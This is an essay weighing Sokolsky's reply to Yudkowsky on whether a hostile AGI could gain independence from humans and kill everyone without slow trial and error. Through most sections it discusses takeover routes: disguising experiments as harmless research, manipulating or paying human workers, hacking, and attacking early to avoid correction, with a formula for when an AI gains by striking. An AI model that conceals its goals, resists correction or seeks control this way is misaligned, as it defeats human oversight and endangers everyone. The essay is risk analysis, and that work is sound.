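# Can AGI destroy us without trial and error? Nikita Sokolsky's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky

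## Yudkowsky's claim and Sokolsky's objection

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. Researchers who worry about AGI are mostly concerned that it might lead to a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work, whose goals are incompatible with human survival. They disagree about how fast that danger would arrive. A mind running on computers can write, plan and persuade from its first day, but it cannot mine ore or assemble a machine until something in the physical world acts for it. If it took decades to gain that physical ability, humans might have time to notice a mistake and correct it, but they would not if it took only days.

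Two essays from June 2022 take opposite sides on whether AGI can destroy us without trial and error. Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI ruin* (2022) on 5 June on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. He has warned of extinction by AI for many years, including in a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a critique of the AI safety community, treats him as that community's central figure. Nikita Sokolsky, a LessWrong reader who hosted the forum's *LW/ACX/EA Seattle summer meetup* (2022), replied about a week later with *Contra EY* (2022).

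Sokolsky had never posted on LessWrong before and described the piece as an edited copy of an article from a personal blog. A commenter called anonymousaisafety had made similar arguments some months earlier, and Sokolsky later added a long passage by that commenter on factories and a short one on simulation, so some of the most technical parts of the case are not Sokolsky's own. Another commenter agreed that an AI cannot create robots by magic, but doubted that humanity would last a year after the release of an AGI that could plan as well as most accountants. That commenter promised a full rebuttal, said it was 45% finished, and then apparently deactivated the account. The post carries no retraction. Yudkowsky took up the question of experiments in later writing.

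### The first three points of "AGI Ruin"

"AGI Ruin" is Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosts a later edition with a new introduction. In both editions, the first three points contain the argument that Sokolsky attacks.

Point 1 is that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets a ceiling for AI. Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human Go knowledge in about a day. *The Problem*, a later statement of the same case, uses the related program AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of the game to a level beyond any human player in three days, without studying human games. There is also a theoretical argument. One bit of evidence can at best rule out half of the probability a reasoner has spread over competing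 hypotheses, so singling out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes at least log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million hypotheses. Human scientists use vastly more evidence than that, so a better reasoner has a lot of room to improve on them.

Both arguments are sound within their scope, but neither settles whether an AGI would need experiments. AlphaZero did learn by trial and error. It lost an enormous number of games to itself, and this was practical because a computer reproduces the rules of Go exactly and plays a game in moments. The limit of log₂ N bits concerns how much a mind can learn from evidence. If two designs fit everything anyone has ever measured, and only one of them works, someone has to make another measurement to find out which.

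Sokolsky mainly disputes point 2. In it, Yudkowsky claims that a mind with enough cognitive power and any reasonably broad channel for affecting the world, such as an internet connection, would have little trouble becoming overpowering and independent of human infrastructure. He illustrates this with a nanotechnology scenario in which an AI orders custom proteins and gets an unwitting human to combine them. The proteins form a nanofactory, a molecular-scale machine that assembles other machines with atomic precision. The nanofactory then makes "diamondoid bacteria", self-replicating microscopic machines of diamond-like material, which spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

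Point 3 concerns the "first critical try", the first run of an AI able to kill everyone. Alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that its makers can live with, has to succeed on that run, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success, which an AGI would meet by performing some huge feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. Yudkowsky thinks humans would solve alignment if they had a century and the unlimited retries that science normally allows.

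### What a lower bound commits Yudkowsky to

Yudkowsky offers the nanotechnology story as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. Point 2 asserts that some route to independence exists, so ruling out one route does not refute it. In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), a point-by-point response to the list, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told readers who dislike the nanotechnology example to ignore it, because a sufficiently intelligent system that can talk to humans "simply wins, period". On this view, the only open question is how much intelligence is enough.

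That makes point 2 hard to argue with, perhaps too hard. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, connects this attitude to what Yudkowsky has called Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer can be confident that a much smarter player will win without knowing which moves it will make. Anyone who takes this as an axiom has no reason to examine particular routes. Nintil objects that people know the laws of physics roughly, and some social science, so they can foresee the main steps an AI would have to take, even if the details would surprise them. These steps include finding ways to direct human workers and, plausibly, building robots.

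Besides the axiom, "AGI Ruin" appeals to detailed earlier analysis of what nanotechnology could do at a minimum, and Yudkowsky considers those minimum capabilities "sufficient to carry the point". His argument therefore depends partly on the nanotechnology example. If the example fails, point 2 might still be true, but its defenders would need to describe another route or give a reason to believe that an unknown one exists. Nintil offers something like this, while assuming that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI cannot improve itself much, and that it manipulates people no better than the most skilled con artist. Nintil argues that the AI's speed, memory and superior planning would still make it very dangerous. But this danger would come from a contest over resources, which gives little support to the idea of everyone dropping dead in the same second.

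### Sokolsky's five premises

Sokolsky begins by splitting the nanotechnology story into engineering stages: design the proteins, adapt them to what commercial suppliers can make, design the replicating machines, place the orders. In the story every stage works the first time. Yudkowsky never argues for this, and Sokolsky finds it surprising that so few readers object. The argument against it runs through the whole post without numbering, and comes to this:

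1. To do without humans, an AGI needs technology that does not exist.
2. New physical technology needs trial and error: someone builds it, sees how it fails, and tries again.
3. Until the AGI has that technology, the trials run through human hands.
4. This takes about 30 years or more.
5. An AGI with goals of its own will not kill the people it depends on.

Sokolsky concludes that sudden extinction soon after AGI arrives is implausible, and that humans could perhaps use the time to manage the AI's access to the physical world.

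Whether the necessary technology exists (premise 1) depends on when AGI arrives. A commenter on *Contra EY* expected humans to have built fully automated factories and capable military robots by then, so the AGI would already have much of what it needs. Informed people disagree widely about when AI could sustain itself without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR says this is nearly imminent, while the writer Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen.

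The most useful exchange in the comments about the need for trial and error began with the remark that people who discover something by experiment often find afterwards that they could have worked it out without one. Someone replied that almost every software failure, from a broken test to a company-wide outage, looks avoidable in hindsight, yet nobody writes large programs without failing repeatedly. The same commenter suspected that physical engineering is similar, except that the explanation may come decades later and from a physicist. This gives Sokolsky only limited support, because if the information that would have prevented a failure was available beforehand, then human limits caused the failure, and a better mind might have avoided it. The premise that trial and error is necessary is safe only for failures that nobody could have predicted from the existing record.

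Yudkowsky accepts a version of premise 3, since his story includes a human who mixes the proteins. He and Sokolsky disagree about how many people the AI would need and for how long. Sokolsky bases his figure of 30 years on how long past inventions took to mature, whereas *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on automated production, estimates that making robots and machines at scale would take only a few years once someone knows what to build.

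Premise 5 rests on the AI's need for human supply chains, so it covers only an AI that wants to survive after killing humans. Sokolsky separately argues that an AI that wants humans dead and does not care whether it survives could only do things that humans could already do to themselves, such as starting a nuclear war, or things that again need decades of development. One commenter replied that such an AI is dangerous in either case. If ending the world is easy for humans, the AI is dangerous because it wants to do it and few humans do. If it is hard, the AI is dangerous because it will be better at it than humans are. None of the five premises addresses this, because they concern an AI's dependence on people, which does not restrain an AI indifferent to its own survival.

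### Three readings of "without trial and error"

The phrase can mean that an AI gets a new device to work with no experiments at all, with a few, or with many that it runs very fast. A commenter on *Contra EY* thought the whole dispute came down to how long each cycle of feedback takes and how much the AI learns from it. That suggests a rough formula. Suppose a project needs B bits of information about the physical world that existing data do not contain. If each trial yields b bits and takes time t, and m trials run side by side, the project takes about

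T ≈ (B × t) / (b × m).

"No experiments" means B is zero. "Few experiments" means B is small, or the AI chooses its trials so well that b is large. "Many fast experiments" allows B to be large and relies on a short t or a large m, though parallel trials help only when one trial doesn't have to wait for another's result.

Yudkowsky's story, as told, includes no experiments. Mowshowitz comes close to defending that reading by arguing that an AGI with enough processing power already knows whatever it could learn from its data. But point 2 would still hold if the AGI ran a few experiments, or many fast ones, as long as they finished before humans understood what was going on. A later item in "AGI Ruin" suggests that Yudkowsky has a small number in mind. He writes that a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so any AI that can build it must carry over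 abilities it learned on problems that are less expensive to train on.

For Sokolsky's conclusion to follow, an AGI's experiments would have to be both numerous and slow. If fifty discreet experiments over a few months were enough, the answer to the question in the post's subtitle would be no, but everyone would still be dead within the year. Another commenter on the post accepted that AGI would need lots of trial and error and doubted only that it would be as slow as humans. This commenter thought that an AI working in secret might be slow, but that one with human cooperation should do research a good deal faster than humans do. Cooperation would let people see at least some of what the AI was doing. A third commenter suggested that the AI could make this less risky for itself by proposing experiments that look innocent and bring real benefits.

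A contributor to a related LessWrong thread, *We will be around in 30 years*, applied point 3 to the AGI, arguing that it too has to succeed on the first try and must run many experiments undetected to learn enough physics. The comparison is fair for the final attack, which an AI could not easily repeat, but weaker for the preparations. An AI could try again after a failed protein order that looked like ordinary research, whereas by Yudkowsky's definition humans get no second attempt after failing to align a superintelligence.

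### What Sokolsky concedes

Sokolsky accepts most of Yudkowsky's view, agreeing that humans are "nothing to a hypothetical team of AGIs", that an AGI's motives may be alien to us, and that Yudkowsky's predictions, including nanofactories, will likely come true in the long term. But Sokolsky objects that Yudkowsky skips over the difficulty of getting from a mind in a computer to one that can operate without the human race.

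In Sokolsky's forecast, AGI appears around 2040, in line with the forecasting site Metaculus at the time. A few peaceful years follow, in which people mock alignment researchers for predicting doom. The AGI then spends at least 30 years persuading humanity to hand over its supply chains and run complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and kills everyone once it no longer needs us. Current forecasts often put AGI much earlier. One quoted on Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defining it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

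In this forecast the first critical try still happens, some decades later than Yudkowsky expects, and humans have wasted the time in between. In MIRI's edition, Yudkowsky also expects a dangerous AI to show no sign of bad intentions until it is nearly certain of winning. Humans would therefore learn very little about the AI's plans from thirty years of good behaviour, and they would need some other reason to keep it away from factories and laboratories. One commenter on *Contra EY* ran into the same difficulty after offering to bet against extinction within a year of AGI. When asked what unambiguous sign would change their mind while there was still time to act, the commenter could not think of one.

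## How long it would take, and why the AI would need people

### The thirty-year estimate

Nobody has watched an AGI develop a new physical technology, so Sokolsky estimates the time from human examples. *Contra EY* starts with a list by Patrick Collison, of the payments company Stripe, of ambitious projects that people finished quickly. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days, for example, and Moderna had a first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Sokolsky sets these cases aside because each built on decades of earlier work. Nobody has ever made anything like a nanofactory, so Sokolsky compares it with the first aeroplane, not with a slightly better one in 1944. The cases that Sokolsky considers comparable took much longer:

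| Technology | Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers begin work | First mass-manufactured aeroplane | 27 |
| Submarine | *Nautilus*, a proof of concept, 1800 | *Hunley*, able to sink a warship, 1863 | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity, 1905 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis, 1984 | Mass manufacture, 2020 | 36 |

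Sokolsky adds LED lighting and digital photography, at around 30 years each. Thirty years is near the bottom of this range, so Sokolsky has not inflated the estimate by picking the slowest cases. But each number depends on when the counting starts and stops.

Sokolsky counts 27 years of development for the aeroplane, with 4 years until the Wright brothers had a working prototype and another 23 until mass manufacture. One commenter put the development time at 15 years, pointing out that 200,000 aeroplanes served in the First World War, before anyone mass-manufactured them. (Counting from the brothers' first work, as Sokolsky does, the war ended in about year 19.) Which number is relevant depends on what the AI has to build. A nanofactory that could copy itself would not need a mass-production stage, so the fair comparison would be the 4 years. If the AI has to replace the world's industrial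 workforce with machines, 27 is closer.

The atomic bomb is a weaker example, because Einstein was not trying to build one in 1905. Physicists did not know that uranium nuclei could split until the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. A commenter argued that there was little pressure to improve submarines for much of those 63 years, and that a fairer count would begin when people started deliberately working on the problem. An AGI trying to develop a technology would not neglect it for decades. It might still have to wait for advances in other fields, as inventors have often had to wait for better materials.

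mRNA vaccines appear in both of Sokolsky's lists, at 45 days and at 36 years. Moderna could move in 45 days because other people had already spent the 36 years. An AGI's timetable would likewise depend on how much of what it needs already exists when it arrives, and this makes any fixed number of years hard to defend.

Those 45 days produced a vaccine that nobody had yet tested on people, and the trials took most of the rest of 2020. AI-designed drugs also have to go through trials. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the drug company Insilico Medicine announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test before approval, of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A better design program would not shorten this by much, because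 doctors have to give the drug to patients and wait to see how their lungs respond. A hostile AI could ignore regulators and skip the delays caused by paperwork and caution, but it would still have to wait to see whether whatever it was testing worked.

### Rising research effort

Sokolsky also draws on economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2018), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb treat the rate of progress in a field as a product:

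rate of progress = research productivity × research effort.

The density of computer chips has grown at a roughly constant exponential rate since 1971, while the research effort behind it has risen 18-fold. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. Sokolsky concludes that an AGI would also need exponentially growing resources, and that after making the easy improvements to its own intelligence, it would need years for each further one.

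But the finding is about effort and doesn't imply a minimum number of years. If productivity falls by 6.8% a year, effort has to double about every ten years to keep progress steady. An AGI that could run many copies of itself might supply several of those doublings at once, and by the same equation progress would then speed up. The finding helps Sokolsky more because of what it counts as effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by research spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. Copies of an AGI would add a lot of thinking but no clean rooms, so a field short of clean rooms would not move 18 times faster with 18 times as many thinkers.

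A commenter on *Contra EY* also thought that Sokolsky had overlooked the benefits of past progress. The commenter suggested that an AGI that appeared in 1760 might need 80 years to get established because it would have to discover so much basic science, whereas one that appears now can start from the physics and chemistry in textbooks.

### Pencils, factories and chips

Even if thirty years is an overestimate, the AI would depend on people in the meantime. Sokolsky illustrates this with *I, Pencil*, a pamphlet about what it takes to make a pencil. Loggers need saws, trucks and rope. The wood travels by rail to a factory that runs on electricity, the graphite comes from Sri Lanka and the rubber from Indonesia, and the lacquer is made from castor beans. Sokolsky puts the workforce behind all this at tens of millions of people, whose work an AI would have to do itself if it killed them.

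A commenter replied that someone who needs only a handful of pencils can make them without the worldwide system. An AI likewise would not have to replace the whole economy, only the parts that keep the AI running. But those parts include chip manufacturing and power generation, which are much harder than making pencils. Cotra and Lee discuss a useful test of when an AI has got that far. Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient when they are integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots well enough to keep growing their own population without human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed all humans, such systems could repair their equipment, keep the power stations going and expand.

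An AI could not save time by hacking into an automated factory and having it make something else, though people who doubt that this would take long often suggest it. The commenter anonymousaisafety explains that an automated factory makes a specific set of products, and someone has to physically adjust the machinery before it can make different ones. People also bring in the raw materials, move half-finished goods between automated lines, and test or assemble the final product. 3D printers are less flexible than people think, since they can handle only certain shapes and materials, and most of what they print is parts that someone still has to clean up and bolt together.

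An AI would therefore need a bootstrapping period, in which it uses human-run factories to build the equipment that would let it do without them. Humans could not easily get this equipment ready in advance, because engineers design a product before the tools for making it. Even if the AI bought a factory or persuaded its owners to cooperate, it would still have to wait for new tooling and parts.

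anonymousaisafety estimates that a chip plant takes 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished products, even with all the machinery in place. Customers rarely notice the delay because plants make the same chips continuously. The commenter can imagine a superintelligence cutting the time to 10 weeks or perhaps to one, but only by designing and installing faster machines, which would also take time. If each generation of chips had to wait for the one before, an AI could go through two or three a year at 14 to 24 weeks each, or at least 65 in thirty years. It's hard to see why an AI would need that many, so the factory argument supports a delay of months or years much better than Sokolsky's three decades.

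### Robots since 2022

Sokolsky's forecast also relied on the state of robots in 2022. The robots in Boston Dynamics' videos followed programmed routines on courses that people had laid out. The dog-like models ran for about 90 minutes on a battery, no robot could carry a computer big enough for an AGI, and there were far too few robots to take over supply chains. Commenters replied that an AGI could control robots remotely, and that batteries and production would have improved by the time it existed.

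The claim about programmed routines is now the most outdated. *Smarter Robots, Better People* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, describes robots with "world models", internal representations that let them rehearse an action before performing it, so their makers need to collect less real-world data. Carmakers including GM, Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz also simulate whole plants in software to look for improvements, according to Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* This should make a new production line quicker to plan, although someone still has to install it.

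In August 2026, when a fully automated economy was still a forecast, Binder (2026) argued in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots will proliferate if AI can do all the mental work that humans do. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) had tentatively estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* that the first doubling of the number of robots would take on the order of a year, whereas the world's most recent doubling took six years.

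Davidson and Hadshar, who call their work a rough research note, also expect growth to accelerate as robots become easier to make. They think the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If that number of doublings is k, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first k doublings take k years, the next k take k/2 years, and so on. A thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings, would take about two years if k = 1 and seven and a half years if k = 5. At today's rate it would take sixty years.

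By these numbers, thirty years looks much too long for the building stage. But they leave out the invention stage, because they measure time from the point when robots and other machines can already do every job involved in making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical automation to start later and go more slowly than the automation of mental work. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI model at once, but producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfected design.

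Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before the robots arrive. It could watch them through phone cameras and microphones, advise them as they work, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would double from better individual work, triple from better-run organisations, and double again as office workers move into manual jobs, making it about ten times as high in all. If that is even roughly right, Sokolsky is wrong to assume that dependence on "imperfect human hands" would keep an AGI to a human pace.

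An AGI also might not need decades of persuasion to get control of supply chains. Davidson and Hadshar think people would have strong reasons of their own to automate, since cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and rival states would compete for the military technology. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in that competition. Competing governments would probably not stop to consider whether the AI could manage without people.

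All this suggests that bootstrapping would take several years to perhaps a decade or two if humans cooperate. Nobody on the *Contra EY* thread argued in detail that it would take less than a year.

### Would the AI wait?

Sokolsky assumes that an AGI with long-term goals would leave humans alone for as long as it needed them. One commenter found this odd, because an AI that faces shutdown, or reprogramming with different goals, is certain to fail at its present ones. It might do better to attack early and try to rebuild an economy from whatever was left, even if the attempt would probably fail.

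The choice can be put as a gamble. Let p be the chance that the AI manages to rebuild after an early attack, and q the chance that it escapes correction if it waits. If humans do correct it, suppose that the corrected AI still achieves a share v of what the original wanted. Attacking early is then the better bet when

p > q + (1 − q)v.

The commenter treats q and v as zero, so any chance of rebuilding is good enough. Another commenter replied that p would be tiny at first. Humans could slowly rebuild a technological civilisation from nothing, but an AI that runs on huge data centres and advanced chips could not if it couldn't maintain them. This second commenter also thought v might be well above zero, because an AI might accept a friendlier version of itself, or modify itself before humans did.

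In Sokolsky's forecast people trust the AI, so q is high and waiting makes sense. If people discover the AI's goals and move to stop it, q falls towards zero and the risk of an early attack grows. Dependence on humans therefore restrains an AI least when humans are trying to correct it. An attack with a tiny p would probably end the AI, but it could still kill people.

Sokolsky claims that an AGI indifferent to its own survival would "at worst" somewhat increase existing risks. One commenter thought this badly understated the danger. The commenter would be very worried if a country set out to destroy humanity, and thought an AGI would be worse because a country is made up of people who mostly want to live.

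*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, partly supports Sokolsky's argument. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. After studying three familiar global dangers, it concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but was not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade humans to help while concealing what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without human support.

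The last requirement applies even to an AI that is willing to die. Humans are so numerous and widely scattered that some would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to keep working to kill them after the society that powered and repaired it had begun to collapse. It would need much of the independence that Sokolsky says takes decades. This obstacle protects people only from extinction. A catastrophe that killed most people and then disabled the AI would not count as extinction in RAND's analysis, and the team did not study the new technologies that Yudkowsky has in mind.

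### Hacking and persuasion

One commenter objected that an AI could do enormous harm by hacking, which requires no new physical technology. Another replied that the important American weapons and military communications systems aren't connected to the ordinary internet, though a superintelligence could probably still get into them with more work. Hacking has advanced a great deal since that exchange. Binder reports that, days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily placed export controls on it because of its hacking abilities.

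Hackers also learn by trial and error, but a failed attempt can take seconds and needs no factory, so Sokolsky's argument about slow experiments hardly applies to hacking. Hacking is less useful for making an AI independent of people, because an AI can hack equipment to disable or control it but can't take over a factory that runs without people if none exists.

Persuasion and payment are more useful to such an AI because they get it workers. A commenter argued that an AI would dominate people rather than exterminate them for as long as it needed their labour, and that a person with an old grievance can end up betraying their own country. Sokolsky answered that even manipulation is hard without a physical presence, and asked how an AI would become confident in its methods without trial and error. Someone on the thread replied that it could practise online, where most failures would have almost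 no consequences for it. That seems right for ordinary paid work, which people already accept from employers they have never met, but not for getting someone to do something obviously terrible.

In Yudkowsky's own later story, the AI relies on human labour for a time. The story appears in his 2025 book with Soares and features a fictional AI called Sable. According to *Book review* on I'd Rather Be Writing, Sable copies itself to outside servers and then causes a medical disaster that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. They respond by building more computing power for it. Only later does Sable develop molecular machines and fusion reactors, and humanity dies as Sable's industry heats the planet, with no coordinated strike. This is much closer to Sokolsky's forecast than the 2022 nanotechnology story was.

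An AI's need for people is not much more reassuring, because people can lose control long before the AI stops needing them. A comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes this argument against the RAND report. An AI with lasting control over a population could order people to do whatever it wanted, and it would have no reason to hurry. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause such a loss of control. Axios says that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, but also that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. An AI could acquire these abilities while humans were still running all the factories.

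## Whether simulation can replace experiments

A commenter on *Contra EY* thought the whole disagreement might depend on how well an AGI can simulate physical systems. An AGI that could simulate them perfectly could run its trials inside a computer, without needing laboratories or people, or waiting weeks for parts. If its simulations fell short of some high standard, people would have to run experiments for it at human speed. The commenter was optimistic about simulation, arguing that physicists already know every law an AI would need to take over the world, and lack only efficient software and enough computing power.

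### AlphaFold and protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read a protein's amino acid sequence, but for decades they had to find its shape by laborious experiment. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from sequences much better than any earlier system. Yudkowsky cites it as an answer to critics of the nanotechnology story, who used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. AlphaFold learned a shortcut from shapes that laboratories had already measured, without calculating the forces between all the atoms.

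Sokolsky replied in 2022 that predicting simple structures is a long way from designing a nanofactory. AlphaFold gave one stable shape for each protein, although real proteins move and can change shape with conditions such as acidity. It could not predict how several proteins fit together, and it left out the metals and small molecules that many proteins need to function. A commenter thought it unwise to rely on these gaps lasting in such a new technology, and was right about two of them, since AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, metal ions and small molecules, though not always correctly. It still produces mostly static structures, which is a serious limitation for designing a machine with moving parts.

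Designing a protein means going the other way, from a desired function to a sequence. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs small proteins that stick to a chosen target, which is useful for medicines and diagnostic tests. Its reported success rate among tested designs was between 10% and 100%, depending on the target, without rounds of improvement in the laboratory. So some new physical objects now work on the first attempt. Even at a 10% success rate, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 designs works, if the failures are independent. But somebody has to test the designs to find out which ones work, and sticking to a target is one simple job, while the proteins of a nanofactory would have to do many different jobs together.

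### What an exact simulation would cost

Sokolsky later added an argument by anonymousaisafety, the commenter who also wrote the passage on factories. The commenter argues that perfect simulation rests on two assumptions: that physical processes are computable at all, and that a computer can compute them efficiently.

The first assumption is unproven because nobody has shown that a computer could reproduce every physical process exactly. Computers work through whole numbers in separate steps, whereas physics describes most things with quantities that vary continuously. This matters little in practice, since engineers need only finite precision, and anonymousaisafety grants that an approximation might be enough.

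Efficiency is a more serious problem. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved efficiently, and NP is the class in which a proposed solution can be checked efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a list of 300 names, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so an efficient method for any of them would solve them all, and P would equal NP. Most experts think no such method exists.

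anonymousaisafety points out that many tasks people use to measure intelligence are this hard or harder, and concludes that an AGI could not solve them perfectly in a reasonable time. But the commenter's own examples include Go, and AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the world's best human players in 2016 and 2017 without playing perfectly. It only had to make fewer mistakes than its opponents. An engineer has no opponent to make mistakes, and a bridge that is better designed than its rivals can still fall down, so the comparison with games helps the AI less than it first seems to.

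Quantum mechanics creates a separate difficulty for simulating chemistry. An exact description of a group of quantum particles needs a separate number, called an amplitude, for every combination of states the particles could be in. Fifty particles with two possible states each need 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing them takes 18 million gigabytes, and each extra particle doubles that. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Tracking each electron on a coarse grid, with ten points along each of three dimensions, takes 10⁸⁴ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

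A quantum computer could hold such a state directly, and one commenter thought an AGI would probably need one to simulate proteins faithfully. In that case, anonymousaisafety notes, ordinary data centres would be of little use to the AI for this purpose. Another commenter objected that the exponential cost comes from superpositions of enormous numbers of states, and that a working nanomachine does not need to be in such a superposition. The reply was that ordinary chemical reactions involve them too, and that people looking for better catalysts to make fertiliser, or for room-temperature superconductors, still largely try one chemical after another.

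### Accuracy against running time

Physicists reduce the computation needed by approximating. A commenter who simulates materials professionally agreed that exact calculations are impossibly slow, but said that different levels of approximation work quite well for different purposes. Researchers can also use quantum calculations on a few atoms to fit a faster model of many atoms.

The band gap shows how far this goes. It is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. The usual method, density functional theory, describes how densely the electrons fill each part of the material and avoids tracking all of them jointly. In its simplest form it often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method, called GW, has come within about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide, but its running time grows roughly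 with the fourth power of the number of electrons, against the third power for the simpler one. Suppose the simpler method takes a minute for 100 electrons and the two differ only in these powers:

| Electrons | Simpler method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A small protein has several thousand electrons. Both methods run in polynomial time, so a problem can be in P and still be impractical to solve. A thousand times the computing power would let GW handle only 5.6 times as many electrons. A superintelligence might well find better approximations than human physicists have. Nobody knows how much better they could be, and AlphaFold is a reason not to assume that current methods are near the limit.

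anonymousaisafety describes the same trade in electrical engineering. A circuit simulator advances in small time steps, and smaller steps give more accurate results but take longer. Nvidia had announced an AI tool that did in 3 seconds a calculation that normally took 3 hours, with 94% accuracy. The commenter thought this was a huge gain for everyday design work, but would still run the slow calculation before sending a design to a factory, because a mistake at that point costs weeks or months.

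Materials scientists use rough simulations to discard most candidate materials before making the rest. An AI could go further and reduce years of laboratory work to a few well-chosen tests. Eliminating tests entirely is harder. Even an exact solution for pure silicon would not give the band gap of a particular piece, because that depends on the piece's impurities and temperature, which somebody has to measure.

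Some people who share Yudkowsky's view reply that a proof that a problem is hard applies only to the problem as stated, and that a clever enough AI would find a way around it. They compare this with code-breaking, in which attackers often recover a secret by timing the machine that does the encryption instead of breaking the mathematics. The comparison works for an AI trying to get a password. But if a molecule is too hard to simulate, an AI could either choose a different molecule or run an experiment by making the molecule and seeing what happens.

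### Designing around the hard cases

The best reply to anonymousaisafety's argument is that an AGI could choose a different molecule. NP-hardness results concern the worst cases, which a designer can avoid. Finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet most proteins in living cells fold in seconds or less, presumably because evolution discarded the ones that didn't. A commenter on *Contra EY* expected an AGI to avoid hard cases too, by building complicated devices from many simple parts that it could predict well. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow remarks that, apart from code-breaking, people are running out of practical problems that would still require P = NP. An AGI's problems could also be NP-hard in general but easy in the cases it cares about. Sokolsky's post left out this possibility when it presented a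 choice between P = NP and an AGI whose problems happen not to be NP-hard.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues in his essay *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can predict their behaviour faster than by following it step by step. He also argues that every such system contains pockets where shortcuts exist, and that science and technology have mostly kept to those. Wolfram trained a small neural network, with 800,000 parameters, on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. The network predicted the simple patterns correctly and the complicated ones only roughly, with small errors that grew as it went on. Results from such a small network are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but an engineer who can recognise the simple patterns doesn't need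 to predict the complicated ones.

Safety margins also help. If the energy needed to break a bond between carbon atoms varies by 5% with its surroundings, one commenter suggested, the AI can just apply 10% more than it expects to need. This works when too much does no harm. It fails if a neighbouring bond that has to survive is only slightly stronger. Reaction speeds are less forgiving still, because they depend exponentially on the energy barrier E:

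rate ∝ e^(−E/RT).

At room temperature, RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. A typical barrier might be 20 kilocalories per mole, so a 5% error in it changes the predicted speed about fivefold. A designer also has to know how large the errors are before choosing a margin, and usually learns that by comparing predictions with measurements.

Another commenter proposed backups, which could give the whole plan a better than 94% chance of success even if the success rate on each problem is only 94%. If a step has two independent mechanisms and needs only one of them to work, its chance of success is 1 − 0.06², or 99.6%. Without backups, a chain of 50 steps that must all work has only about a 4.5% chance of success (0.94⁵⁰). Two independent mechanisms per step raise that to about 83%, and three raise it to about 99%.

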